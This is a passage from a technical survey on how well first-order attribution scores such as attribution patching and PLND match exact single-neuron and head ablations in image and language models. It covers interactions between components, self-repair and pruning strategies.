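Better estimates wouldn't fully solve this problem. The 2016 study also pruned VGG-16 using the measured effects of removal, and ranking maps by absolute change in loss gave higher accuracy than ranking them by signed change. Even when removing a single map lowers the loss, it disturbs the rest of the network, and Molchanov and colleagues suggest that such disturbances accumulate. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found almost no relation between a network's loss right after pruning and its accuracy after retraining,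 with a Kendall coefficient of 0.02 for ResNet56.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a newer comparison, *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement. They masked each neuron's output in the first convolutional layer and the next three residual blocks of ResNet32. Within layers, the first-order score's correlation with the change in loss was 0.409 on CIFAR-10 and 0.292 on CIFAR-100. Their second-order method reached 0.421 and 0.443. When they pooled the layers on CIFAR-100, the first-order correlation rose from −0.157 with raw scores to 0.457 after they divided each layer's scores by the layer's maximum.

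This doesn't overturn the 2019 result, because the two studies compute their scores differently. Sun and colleagues score a neuron by summing the scores of weights in the layers around it, without a gate after batch normalisation. When the 2019 study scored the convolutional weights directly, its correlation for conv1 in ResNet-18 was 0.726 instead of 0.955. The newer result does show that methods called "first-order scores" can differ greatly in quality. Sun and colleagues also pruned ViT-B/16, an image transformer, but they judged those scores only by the pruned network's accuracy, not against the removal of single neurons.

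Weight size has also been a poor guide to importance in recent work. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed individual weights, which they call neurons, from LeNet-5 and two ResNets. The largest 10 percent of weights overlapped with the 10 percent that mattered most for accuracy by at most about 25 percent, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. However, removing one weight from a ResNet changes accuracy by little more than noise, so some of the mismatch comes from unreliable measurements of importance.

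The most informative recent test is *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which uses a recurrent model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the fly's brain. The model's connections fall into 604 classes, one for each pair of connected cell types. Dhawan set each class to zero in turn in ten trained models and measured two responses to moving patterns. The first-order estimate's rank correlation with these effects was 0.900 for one response and 0.886 for the other. Integrated gradients, which moved all the connections together, had lower correlations of 0.777 and 0.614. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a joint path measures something other than the effect of ablating one component at a time.

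Even with correlations near 0.9, the estimate's top 20 contained on average only half of the true top 20. A rank correlation covers the whole list, so it can be high even when the top, the part a researcher looking for important neurons will use, is partly wrong. Dhawan also replaced each connection's current with its average over other stimuli instead of with zero. An estimate designed for this replacement had a mean correlation of 0.872 with the measured effects, but one designed for replacement with zero had only 0.126. The mismatched estimate still gave most of the important connections high scores, so the choice of replacement mattered much less for finding them than for ranking all 604 connections.

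There is less evidence for transformers that process images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots, and found that the agreement depended on the model. In one of the models, $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect for changes of direction in the instruction, but activation patching showed a negative effect. The patches replaced activations at the level of layers, so the result is weak evidence about single neurons.

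### What carries over to language models

The image studies show that one set of gradients can nearly reproduce the ranking from thousands of separate ablations, averaged over many inputs. They don't test PLND. The closest score they test is mean activation, which lacks the output weights that PLND includes, so its poor results are only indirect evidence about layer-local scores. The convolutional networks also have no softmax attention, so the studies can't show how well any method ranks query and key neurons.

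The batch-normalisation failure is less likely in a language model because normalisation usually acts on a token's whole vector, so a neuron's size doesn't cancel out unless that neuron supplies nearly all of the vector.

Because a language model has many more neurons than the ImageNet classifiers, it usually depends less on each one, which should make the first-order estimate more accurate. But smaller effects are also harder to tell from noise, as the Qwen3-1.7B experiment showed. Building an oracle as stable as the one for the ImageNet classifiers would therefore require ablating many more neurons, with much more text for each.

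## Comparisons with exhaustive removal in language models

Most comparisons with real interventions in language models test attribution patching. Researchers limit the number of forward passes by using small models, short prompts or components larger than a neuron. Syed and colleagues tested the connections between components in a four-layer, attention-only transformer on completing Python docstrings. They patched each connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, measured the change in a logit difference, and compared it with attribution patching's first-order estimate.

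The agreement was weak. A straight line through the points had an R² of 0.27, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.52. The line's slope of 0.531 doesn't establish Syed and colleagues' conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. If each of two quantities is regressed on the other, the two slopes multiply to R², so the line drawn the other way has a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51. By the same reasoning, this would mean that the estimates are half the true effects. The firmer finding is that the estimates were clearly too high for a few outliers, all on connections that leave the model's embeddings (the vectors with which tokens and positions enter the network).

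Yet the same kind of estimate was good at finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand for the docstring task and for two tasks in GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with the right name and completing a span of years with a later year. The main method for comparison was ACDC, which patches connections one after another and permanently removes those with little effect. Syed and colleagues measured how reliably each method ranked connections in the circuit above those outside it. Attribution patching did best on two of the three tasks and on average, although ACDC uses real interventions and needs far more passes.

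Estimated effects can fit the true effects poorly and still rank connections well. Suppose three of six connections belong to the circuit and have true effects of 1, while the other three have true effects of 0. If the estimates are 1, 1 and 13 for the circuit and 0 for the rest, the single overestimate lowers R² to 0.28, but every connection in the circuit still ranks above every connection outside it.

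R² compares the estimate with measured effects, while circuit recovery compares it with circuits people found by hand, which Syed and colleagues call imperfect. ACDC can do worse than attribution patching at circuit recovery even though its individual measurements are exact, because it removes connections greedily and the result depends on their order and on a threshold. Real interventions still helped, since running ACDC on the connections that attribution patching had kept recovered the docstring circuit better than attribution patching alone.

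### Every neuron in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues ran the most thorough neuron-level test, using four openly available Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each feed-forward neuron at each token position as a separate component and scored it after the activation function. In other experiments, the components were the query, key, value and output vectors of every attention head at every position. They patched each component individually to measure its true effect on the log probability of the correct next token.

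The main prompt for testing neurons called for a country after "City: Barcelona", and the replacement values came from the same prompt with Beijing in place of Barcelona. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 20,480 feed-forward neurons, so a seven-token prompt gives 5.2 million components. The first three tokens are the same in both versions, so their activations can't differ, which leaves about 2.9 million neurons to test. The main attention prompt, a 15-token sentence in which Michael gives Jessica a drink, gives 86,400 attention components.

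Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects, rather than reporting a correlation. The count includes computing the estimates and then patching components individually, from the highest estimate down, until all $K$ are found. With a perfect ranking, the patching takes $K$ passes. If the estimate ranks the tenth most important neuron 5,000th, finding the top ten takes at least 5,000 passes, so one badly misranked neuron can determine the result.

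They compared attribution patching with four other searches:

- **Iterative search** patches the components in random order.
- **Blocks** patches groups of components together, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- **Hierarchical search** does the same with groups inside groups.
- **Subsampling** patches random subsets and estimates each component's effect from the subsets that contain it.

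If only one of the 5.2 million neurons had any effect, a group search that split the candidates into three groups at each level would find it in about 42 passes. In a real model, though, many neurons have small effects that add up, and opposite effects in the same group can cancel out, so the search can miss the neurons that cause them.

Attribution patching outperformed all four, and AtP\* improved on it. Both were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts from a web corpus, so their success doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts. When Kramár and colleagues relaxed the target from finding all of the top components to finding 90 percent of them, they saw that AtP\* had missed only a small minority of the important ones.

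Plain attribution patching missed important neurons and attention components for different reasons. It missed many important keys and queries, mostly where the patch changed the attention weights a lot, as saturation predicts. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these errors. For neurons, the largest misses occurred when effects along different paths through the network cancelled, and GradDrop corrected them. GradDrop adds up to 36 backward passes in Pythia-12B, so it is useful only if plain attribution patching has missed something.

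It also matters less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues tested neurons on 100 pairs of prompts that call for "a" or "an", and attention components on 120 pairs with different names. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a set of prompts.

On the names task, AtP\* did notably worse when the experiment put clean values into a corrupted run instead of the reverse, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. They also didn't assess how close the estimated effects are to the true ones, so their results support using gradients to choose which neurons to patch, but not to measure the size of each neuron's effect.

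### A limit on what the ranking missed

In the random-subset check described earlier, each subset that Kramár and colleagues patch contains any given component with a probability $p$ of 0.01 or 0.03. Let $\bar i_+$ be the average effect of the subsets that contain a component, and $\bar i_-$ the average effect of those that don't. To test whether the component's true effect could be as large as $\theta$, they calculate

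$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar i_+ - \bar i_-|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of the difference. If the difference is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01, an effect of 0.05 gives $t = 3$, which rules it out at 99 percent confidence. The smallest $\theta$ that the test can rule out for every remaining component is the upper limit on what the ranking missed.

The subsets contain other components too, and these may interact with the one under test. For pairwise interactions, the expected difference is

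$$\mathbb{E}[\bar i_+ - \bar i_-] = I(n) + p\sum_{m\neq n}\sigma_{nm}$$

where $I(n)$ is the component's own effect and $\sigma_{nm}$ is its interaction with component $m$. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 1 and its interactions with all the others add up to −50. With $p = 0.01$, the expected difference is 0.5, and the test can rule out a value that is in fact correct. A smaller $p$ reduces this bias, but then fewer subsets contain any given neuron and the test needs more passes.

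Kramár and colleagues apply the test to the components outside AtP\*'s top 1,024. On a single pair of prompts with a large miss, the test found the miss reasonably early. On a set of prompts without one, the limit kept tightening as the sample grew. The test takes relatively little compute on a set of prompts because each random subset can use a different pair, whereas patching the top 1,024 components on each of 100 pairs takes 102,400 passes.

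### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the sizes that the Pythia study left out. They patched attention heads in fourteen combinations of model and task, with 144 heads in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the error over the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest true effects.

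They compared attribution patching with integrated gradients, computed separately for each head along its own path. Their method adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the head's activation and $H$ is the Hessian of the output measure. A multi-step version divides the change into equal parts and applies the correction to each.

| Error on the top five heads (%) | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order, 5 steps |
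|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.0 | 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | not run | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | not run | 48.7 |

On the names task, the first-order errors are moderate, and integrating gradients along the path removes most of them in three of the four models. The factual results are harder to interpret. Integrated gradients along a head's own path must converge on the true effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma 2 2B, two ways of following the path agree to within 0.1 points, but both differ from activation patching by about 40 points. The calculations have probably converged, so the remaining error is more likely to come from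 a mismatch between the change that was patched and the path used for the gradients. If so, the factual figures exaggerate the error of the first-order estimate.

The second-order correction, like integrated gradients along a head's own path, takes more computation than patching the head directly, because even one step needs a forward pass and two backward passes.

An alternative is to use the passes to measure some effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a small sample of components and uses the median error in their estimates to adjust the rest. When there are many prompts for the same task, it learns each component's recurring error from the first few. This can correct systematic bias, but the gain depends on errors repeating across prompts.

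In some cases, the estimate ranked heads more accurately than it measured the sizes of their effects. Over all heads, Zhang and Wang found Kendall correlations from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma 2 2B on facts, so the estimate put between 68 and 86 percent of pairs in the right order. In GPT-2 small on the names task, the estimate's top 20 heads included 19 of the true top 20, despite the 18 percent error in the table. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4, so a researcher who checked only the estimate's top 20 would have missed it.

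### Neurons before and after the activation function

Zhang and Wang also tested single feed-forward neurons, in models without gates. One second-order step reduced the error by 56 to 67 percent when they scored neurons before the activation function, but by only 2 to 7 percent when they scored them after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so much of the correctable error must come from the activation function. This supports Kramár and colleagues' decision to score neurons after it. The percentages may be unreliable, because the corresponding summary for attention heads gives reductions of 72 to 90 percent, while thirteen of the fourteen combinations in the main comparison show 62 percent or less.

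Zhang and Wang draw a different conclusion, that the error comes mainly from later layers and not from the component's own nonlinearity. Part of their evidence is a failed correction. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation $a = f(z)$, they tried adding $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, and the error rose above 750 percent. But the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2M}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dM}{da}\,f''(z)$$

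where $M$ is the output measure. The activation function's own contribution is the second term, which includes the gradient $dM/da$. The correction they tried omits this factor, so its failure shows little about how much the activation function matters.

An experiment in Pythia-410M gives a rough idea of how often a first-order estimate goes badly wrong. It covered 3,600 results for heads and neurons, and used the second-order term divided by the first-order estimate as a warning score. The score flagged 40 percent of the estimates. Of these, 36 percent were off by more than half, which accounted for 89 percent of all errors that large, so about 16 percent of all the first-order estimates were off by more than half.

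### Whole blocks and relevance patching

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. Their components are much larger than neurons: the whole output of a feed-forward or attention block at one token, or the whole residual stream there. A prompt has from fewer than a hundred to several hundred components of each kind, depending on the model's depth. The table gives Pearson correlations with the measured effects:

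| Model | Feed-forward, attribution | Feed-forward, relevance | Attention, attribution | Attention, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
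| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

Relevance patching outperformed the other method in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. It also did better on the residual stream in all eight models, scoring 0.968 against 0.753 in GPT-2 small, for example. Both methods did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the near-perfect results in small models may not carry over to larger ones.

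Attribution patching may work for most feed-forward blocks despite the very low correlations. The first block of GPT-2 small works almost like a second embedding, and linear estimates for it can be far off. One extreme value can distort a Pearson correlation, as it did in the example with six connections. A rank correlation would show whether attribution patching puts the other blocks in the right order.

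Jafari and colleagues left out the attention rule and let the ordinary gradient pass through the softmax, so these experiments don't test the form of relevance patching that gives every query and key neuron a score of zero. They did apply the rule that treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, but the rule for activation functions may account for more of the improvement. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether normalisation makes the plain gradient inaccurate by removing normalisation from GPT-2 small and fine-tuning the model to work without it. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate than in a fine-tuned model that kept its normalisation.

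The accuracy of plain attribution patching varies just as much between other models. In the two robot-control models from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, its Pearson correlation with activation patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$. First-order estimates should be more accurate close to the output, where few nonlinear steps remain. Only the final normalisation and the output matrix (and, in Gemma 2, a function that caps the logits) come after the last residual-stream vector before the prediction. Tanyel and Ayvaz use first-order effects at that vector to predict, before any training, the largest effect that patching a single learned direction can have.

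Jafari and colleagues also scored individual neurons in Pythia-70M, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. They kept the neurons that scored above a threshold, replaced the rest with their means, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. Recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Relevance patching chose somewhat better sets than integrated gradients with ten steps, and used much less computation. Because the experiment removes thousands of neurons together, it doesn't measure how accurately either method estimates the effect of removing one.

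### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a detection method against a circuit they already understand, without patching every component. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Patching* for a gradient method that needs no corrupted prompts. The method computes the loss gradients with respect to the weights on several paraphrases of each prompt and looks for directions that the gradients share. It then scores each attention head and each feed-forward weight matrix by how much it contributes to those directions.

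On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method did about as well as attribution patching on connections, or better. The experimenters measured how quickly the model's behaviour changed as they corrupted the highest-ranked units. Every head in the method's top-ten selections for the names task in GPT-2 small belonged to the known circuit. The test covers only 168 units in each model and counts a whole feed-forward matrix as one unit, so a method could pass it without being able to distinguish one neuron from another.

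Two benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons more systematic. InterpBench consists of semi-synthetic transformers trained to implement a circuit chosen in advance. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, includes tests of how well a selected circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for single components. Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with GIM, a modified gradient method designed to find faithful circuits of connections. GIM's errors for individual heads were larger on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 small on the names task, its error was 54.7 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for attribution patching.

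This can happen because a circuit test checks only whether the scores put the right components in the set. A head's score can be half or twice its true effect, and the order within the set can be wrong, without changing the result. For a researcher who wants to know how much one neuron matters, the relevant test is to compare its score with its measured effect.

### PLND

No study seems to have compared PLND's scores with sequential ablation neuron by neuron. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report one, and the language-model experiments above don't test any layer-local score.

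For feed-forward neurons in a model like Llama, PLND's score exactly equals the change in the layer's output, so comparing the two would only test whether the code is correct. Experiments are needed to measure how much the simplified attention formulas distort the ranking of query and key neurons in a model with rotary encoding, and to test whether a large change in a layer's output predicts a large change in the model's loss.

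The nearest evidence on the second question is the earlier experiment in Qwen3-1.7B, but it tested neither single neurons nor PLND's own formula.

The results for attribution patching don't establish how well PLND approximates removing neurons one at a time, because PLND leaves out the direction in which a neuron writes and the response of the later layers. The neuron-level tests of attribution patching also used GPT-2 and Pythia models, whose feed-forward blocks have no gates, and mostly replaced activations with values from another prompt, while researchers have mainly applied PLND to gated models, with zero as the replacement.

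A direct test would take little compute. In Llama 2 7B, ablating 3,000 randomly chosen feed-forward neurons on 100 texts of 100 tokens takes 300,000 forward passes, or about 70 minutes on the processor assumed earlier. With that sample, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.02. But the sample would contain only about four neurons from the top 0.13 percent, which is roughly the share of neurons in the language-specific sets. The experiment should therefore also ablate all 458 neurons in that top group, which would take another 11 minutes.

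The attention formulas take even less computation to check, because the test can stop at the end of the layer. Testing 100 query columns and 100 key columns in each of the 32 layers requires 6,400 single-layer runs per text, about as much computation as 200 full forward passes. Processing 100 texts takes about five minutes.

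## Why single-neuron scores fail when many neurons are removed together

Researchers usually switch off the highest-scoring neurons, and engineers delete the lowest-scoring ones. Both remove many neurons at once, whereas sequential ablation measures the effect of removing each neuron while all the others stay in place, so even exact single-neuron measurements don't determine the effect of removing a set.

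Take two neurons with activations $a = b = 1$, and let the cost of a removal be the drop in the output:

| Output | Cost of removing $a$ | Cost of removing $b$ | Sum | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a + b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the output is $\min(1, a+b)$, either neuron is enough, so neither seems to matter when removed alone. When the output is $ab$, it needs both neurons, so removing one destroys it and removing the other as well has no further effect. Adding the single-neuron scores gives the correct effect of removing both only when the output is $a+b$.

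The cost of removing both neurons minus the sum of their single costs is called their interaction. It is +1 for $\min(1, a+b)$ and −1 for $ab$. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that for any set $C$

$$\mathrm{cost}(C) = \sum_{n \in C} \mathrm{cost}(n) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

where $I(T)$ is the part of the cost of removing $T$ that its smaller subsets don't account for. Testing every pair is not enough either. If the output is $\min(1, a+b+c)$ and all three activations are 1, removing any one or two neurons costs nothing, but removing all three costs 1. A set of 20 neurons has 1,048,555 interaction terms.

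Small interactions between neurons can account for most of the effect of removing many neurons together. Suppose removing any one neuron raises the loss by 0.001, and each pair removed together adds another 0.00001. For 10 neurons, the pairs add 4.5 percent to the sum of the individual increases. For 1,000 neurons, the pairs add about five times the sum of the individual increases. Single-neuron scores that accurately predict the effect of removing a few neurons can therefore be badly wrong when many are removed.

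Layer-local scores have a simpler version of the problem. Removing several feed-forward neurons from one layer changes the block's output by exactly the sum of their terms $h_k w_k$, but the length of that sum can differ from the sum of the terms' lengths. If two neurons each have a PLND score of 2, removing both changes the output by 4 if their terms are identical, by about 2.8 if they are at right angles, and by 0 if they are opposite. The activations from one forward pass are enough to compute the size of the combined change for any set within the layer, but not for a set that spans several layers, because removing an early neuron changes the activations of later ones.

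### Neurons that substitute for or depend on each other

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the three patterns in the table OR, ADDER and AND gates, and work out which methods detect them. Noising an intact run detects all the inputs of ADDER and AND gates, and denoising a corrupted run detects all the inputs of ADDER and OR gates. A greedy search with noising finds one input of an OR gate, because removing $b$ lowers the output by 1 once $a$ has been removed. A first-order estimate finds neither input, because the OR gate's output, $\min(1, a+b)$, is flat around $a = b = 1$.

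Running both kinds of search therefore shows which type of gate each connection in a circuit belongs to. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. In the experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER connections will be misclassified.

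The analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Suppose the output is $\min(1, a+b)\cdot c$, with all three activations equal to 1. Corrupting $a$ alone has no effect because $b$ keeps the minimum at 1. Restoring $a$ alone, in a run where all three are zero, has no effect because $c$ is still zero. Neither search finds $a$, although removing $a$ and $b$ together reduces the output to 0.

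Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising scores for every attention head in several models. In GPT-2 small, on a test of subject-verb agreement whose paired prompts differ in a single word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the names task, where the corrupted prompt repeats no name, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The gap between a head's two scores is an interaction between the head and the rest of the network. It can't exceed the product of the change in the head, the change in the rest of the network, and the curvature of the later layers. Closely matched prompts keep both changes small, so the gap is small too.

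### Self-repair

Redundancy may not show up in the intact model's activations. Suppose $a = 1$, a later neuron computes $b = \max(0, 1-a)$, and the output is $a + b$. Removing $a$ raises $b$ from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1. It falls to 0 only when both are removed. Because $b$ is zero in the intact model, its PLND score is zero, and so is its first-order estimate for zero ablation. This kind of compensation is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after a 2023 study of that name. The study found that later layers partly made up for the loss of an attention layer.

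Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured self-repair in GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task, where three main heads write the correct name and eight others act as backups. Removing the main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 2.57 to only 2.29 logits, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

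Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in the intact model. In the example above, a neuron that is always zero and has the same output weight as $b$ also has the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. The two differ only after the removal of $a$. Their method therefore removes a known set $S$ and measures how much the effect of each remaining part $u$ grows:

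$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over inputs. The method needs two forward passes for each candidate. The next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

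| Method | Detection of the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching in the intact model | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing the main heads | 0.941 |
| The same comparison with AtP\* estimates | 0.938 |

Exact sequential ablation did only slightly better than guessing, and worse than attribution patching. The gradient estimates nearly matched the best result once they were computed both before and after the removal, so a parallel method can find backup neurons if it is rerun on the ablated model.

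However, the researcher has to supply the set to remove. Detection fell to 0.40 with other sets of three heads matched for depth and damage. The score agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further cases, which covered several mechanisms, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that some of the documented backups don't respond to the loss of the main heads. They replaced each head's output with its value on a prompt without a repeated name. Three of the four backups that most resemble the main heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. When the main heads were absent, another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, and one went from harming the task by 0.36 logits to helping it by 0.24.

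Larger groups can interact in the opposite direction. Patching the 26 heads of the names circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 6.19, but patching all 144 heads in the model lowered the lead by only 3.68. When the circuit was already patched, patching the other heads raised the lead by 1.08.

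### Detecting again after silencing the first finds

If a search misses backup neurons while the neurons they back up are active, one remedy is to silence the detected neurons and search again. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in ten models that accept both images and text, looking for neurons that make the model refuse harmful written requests. Each round uses a linear classifier to pick candidate neurons, then replaces each one's activation in turn with its average on harmless requests. The method keeps a candidate if this lowers the probability of a refusal significantly more than doing the same to control neurons. The next round starts with the kept neurons fixed at their averages.

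Across the ten models, the three rounds found 539, 215 and 127 neurons. The first round found 38 to 78 percent of each model's total, so a single pass would have missed many of them. Even three rounds may be too few, since in Gemma-4-31B the third round found 30 neurons, one more than the second.

Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be backups. Each round uses a newly fitted classifier, new control neurons and patching on a limited number of candidates, so a later round can also find neurons that the first did not test. Repeating the search without silencing any neurons would distinguish the two explanations. The main results also give only a combined drop in refusals for the neurons from all three rounds, so it is unclear how much the later ones contributed.

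### Patching and ablation can disagree

Activation patching and ablation can give opposite answers about a set of neurons even when their contributions simply add up. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. If neuron $i$ contributes $c_i(x)$ to the sum on text $x$, then on text $B$

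$$\text{patching from } A \text{ adds } c_i(A) - c_i(B), \qquad \text{ablating adds } -c_i(B)$$

Neither quantity limits the other. Suppose three neurons contribute 1 each on text $A$ and −0.5 each on text $B$, a constant adds 0.5, and the sign of the sum determines the decision. The sum is 3.5 on $A$ and −1 on $B$. Patching any one neuron on $B$ with its value from $A$ raises the sum to 0.5 and reverses the decision, so each neuron is sufficient to change it. Ablating any one neuron on $B$ sets its contribution to zero and raises the sum only to −0.5, so no single neuron is necessary for the decision. Ablating all three, however, raises the sum to 0.5 and reverses the decision.

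The disagreement in this example comes from the replacement values and from measuring a yes-or-no decision. There is no self-repair, and the neurons' effects on the sum don't interact. A study that reports only changed answers can therefore find an apparent interaction that would disappear if it measured logits.

Khemais also trained small transformers to look up the value for a given key. The text contains the key itself in one format and a substitute that the model must translate back in the other. In one network, patching the output of a single feed-forward block changed 85 percent of the answers in a test of 20 pairs, but ablating the weights that produce that output left 57 percent of answers correct.

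In another of these networks, a larger removal undid the damage from a smaller one. Ablating part of one attention head made the network translate keys that needed no translation on 93 percent of inputs in the first format. Ablating part of the same layer's feed-forward block as well brought accuracy on that format back to 99.7 percent, but the network then failed on the other format, where it treated the substitute as the key 97.7 percent of the time. Additive scores can't predict such a reversal from the head's effect alone. Across 39 ablated sets, predictions that ignored interactions became less accurate as the measured interactions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

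### Measuring again after each cut

Greedy ablation handles $\min(1, a+b)$ correctly because it measures $b$ again after removing $a$, finds that its score is now 1, and keeps it. A one-shot cut removes both because it uses only the scores from the intact model.

Greedy ablation can still give a poor set of neurons when neurons depend on each other. Suppose the output is $0.2ab + 0.1c$, all activations equal 1, and we have to remove two neurons. Greedy ablation removes $c$ first, which lowers the output by 0.1, and then $a$ or $b$, for a total drop of 0.3. Removing $a$ and $b$ would have lowered the output by only 0.2.

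To check how much this matters, Molchanov and colleagues compared greedy ablation with testing every combination of filters in the first layer of LeNet3, a small image classifier. The layer has 16 filters, so finding the best eight to remove takes 12,870 tests, while greedy ablation takes 100. Testing every combination was not significantly better than greedy ablation for small numbers of filters, but this result covers only one layer of a very small network.

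The same 2019 study separated the error in estimating scores from the error in reusing old ones. In ResNet-18 without fine-tuning, scores computed once on the intact network led to clearly worse pruning than scores recomputed after every pruning step, even when the fixed scores came from removing each filter and measuring the effect. Exact one-at-a-time ablation was therefore a poor guide to removing many filters, and a better gradient estimate would not have helped.

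Molchanov and colleagues used their first-order score to remove 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101 in a single step, then fine-tuned the network. Its ImageNet error was 25.3 percent, compared with 24.62 percent when they removed 100 neurons at a time and 22.63 percent for the unpruned network. The gradual procedure also trained the network between removals, so part of its advantage may come from that training instead of the updated scores.

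Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, provide a more direct test of the predictions, in a network that calculates the energy of a group of atoms. They removed blocks of features, each larger than a neuron, from one layer and did not retrain. The one-shot prediction adds up first-order estimates from the intact model. The iterative version removes 6.25 percent of the blocks at a time, recomputes the estimates at each step and adds them up. The table gives the average absolute change in energy over 500 arrangements of atoms, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom:

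| Blocks removed | One-shot, predicted | One-shot, actual | Iterative, predicted | Iterative, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 12.62 | 14.09 | 14.64 | 14.45 |
| 75% | 37.49 | 46.63 | 45.70 | 46.63 |

The one-shot prediction is 3 percent too low for the smallest cut and 20 percent too low for the largest. Its Pearson correlation with the actual change across arrangements falls from 0.997 to 0.876. The iterative prediction stays within about 3 percent, because each gradient is used to predict only a small further change.

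But better predictions did not lead to better choices. Compared with the one-shot cut, the iterative procedure did more damage at 25 percent, slightly more at 50 percent, and the same at 75 percent. This differs from the ResNet-18 result, perhaps because all the removed blocks came from one layer, where removing one block can't change the activations of the other candidates. Wang and colleagues also scored, selected and tested the blocks on the same 500 arrangements, so the predictions probably look somewhat better than they would on new data.

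### Learning scores from random removals

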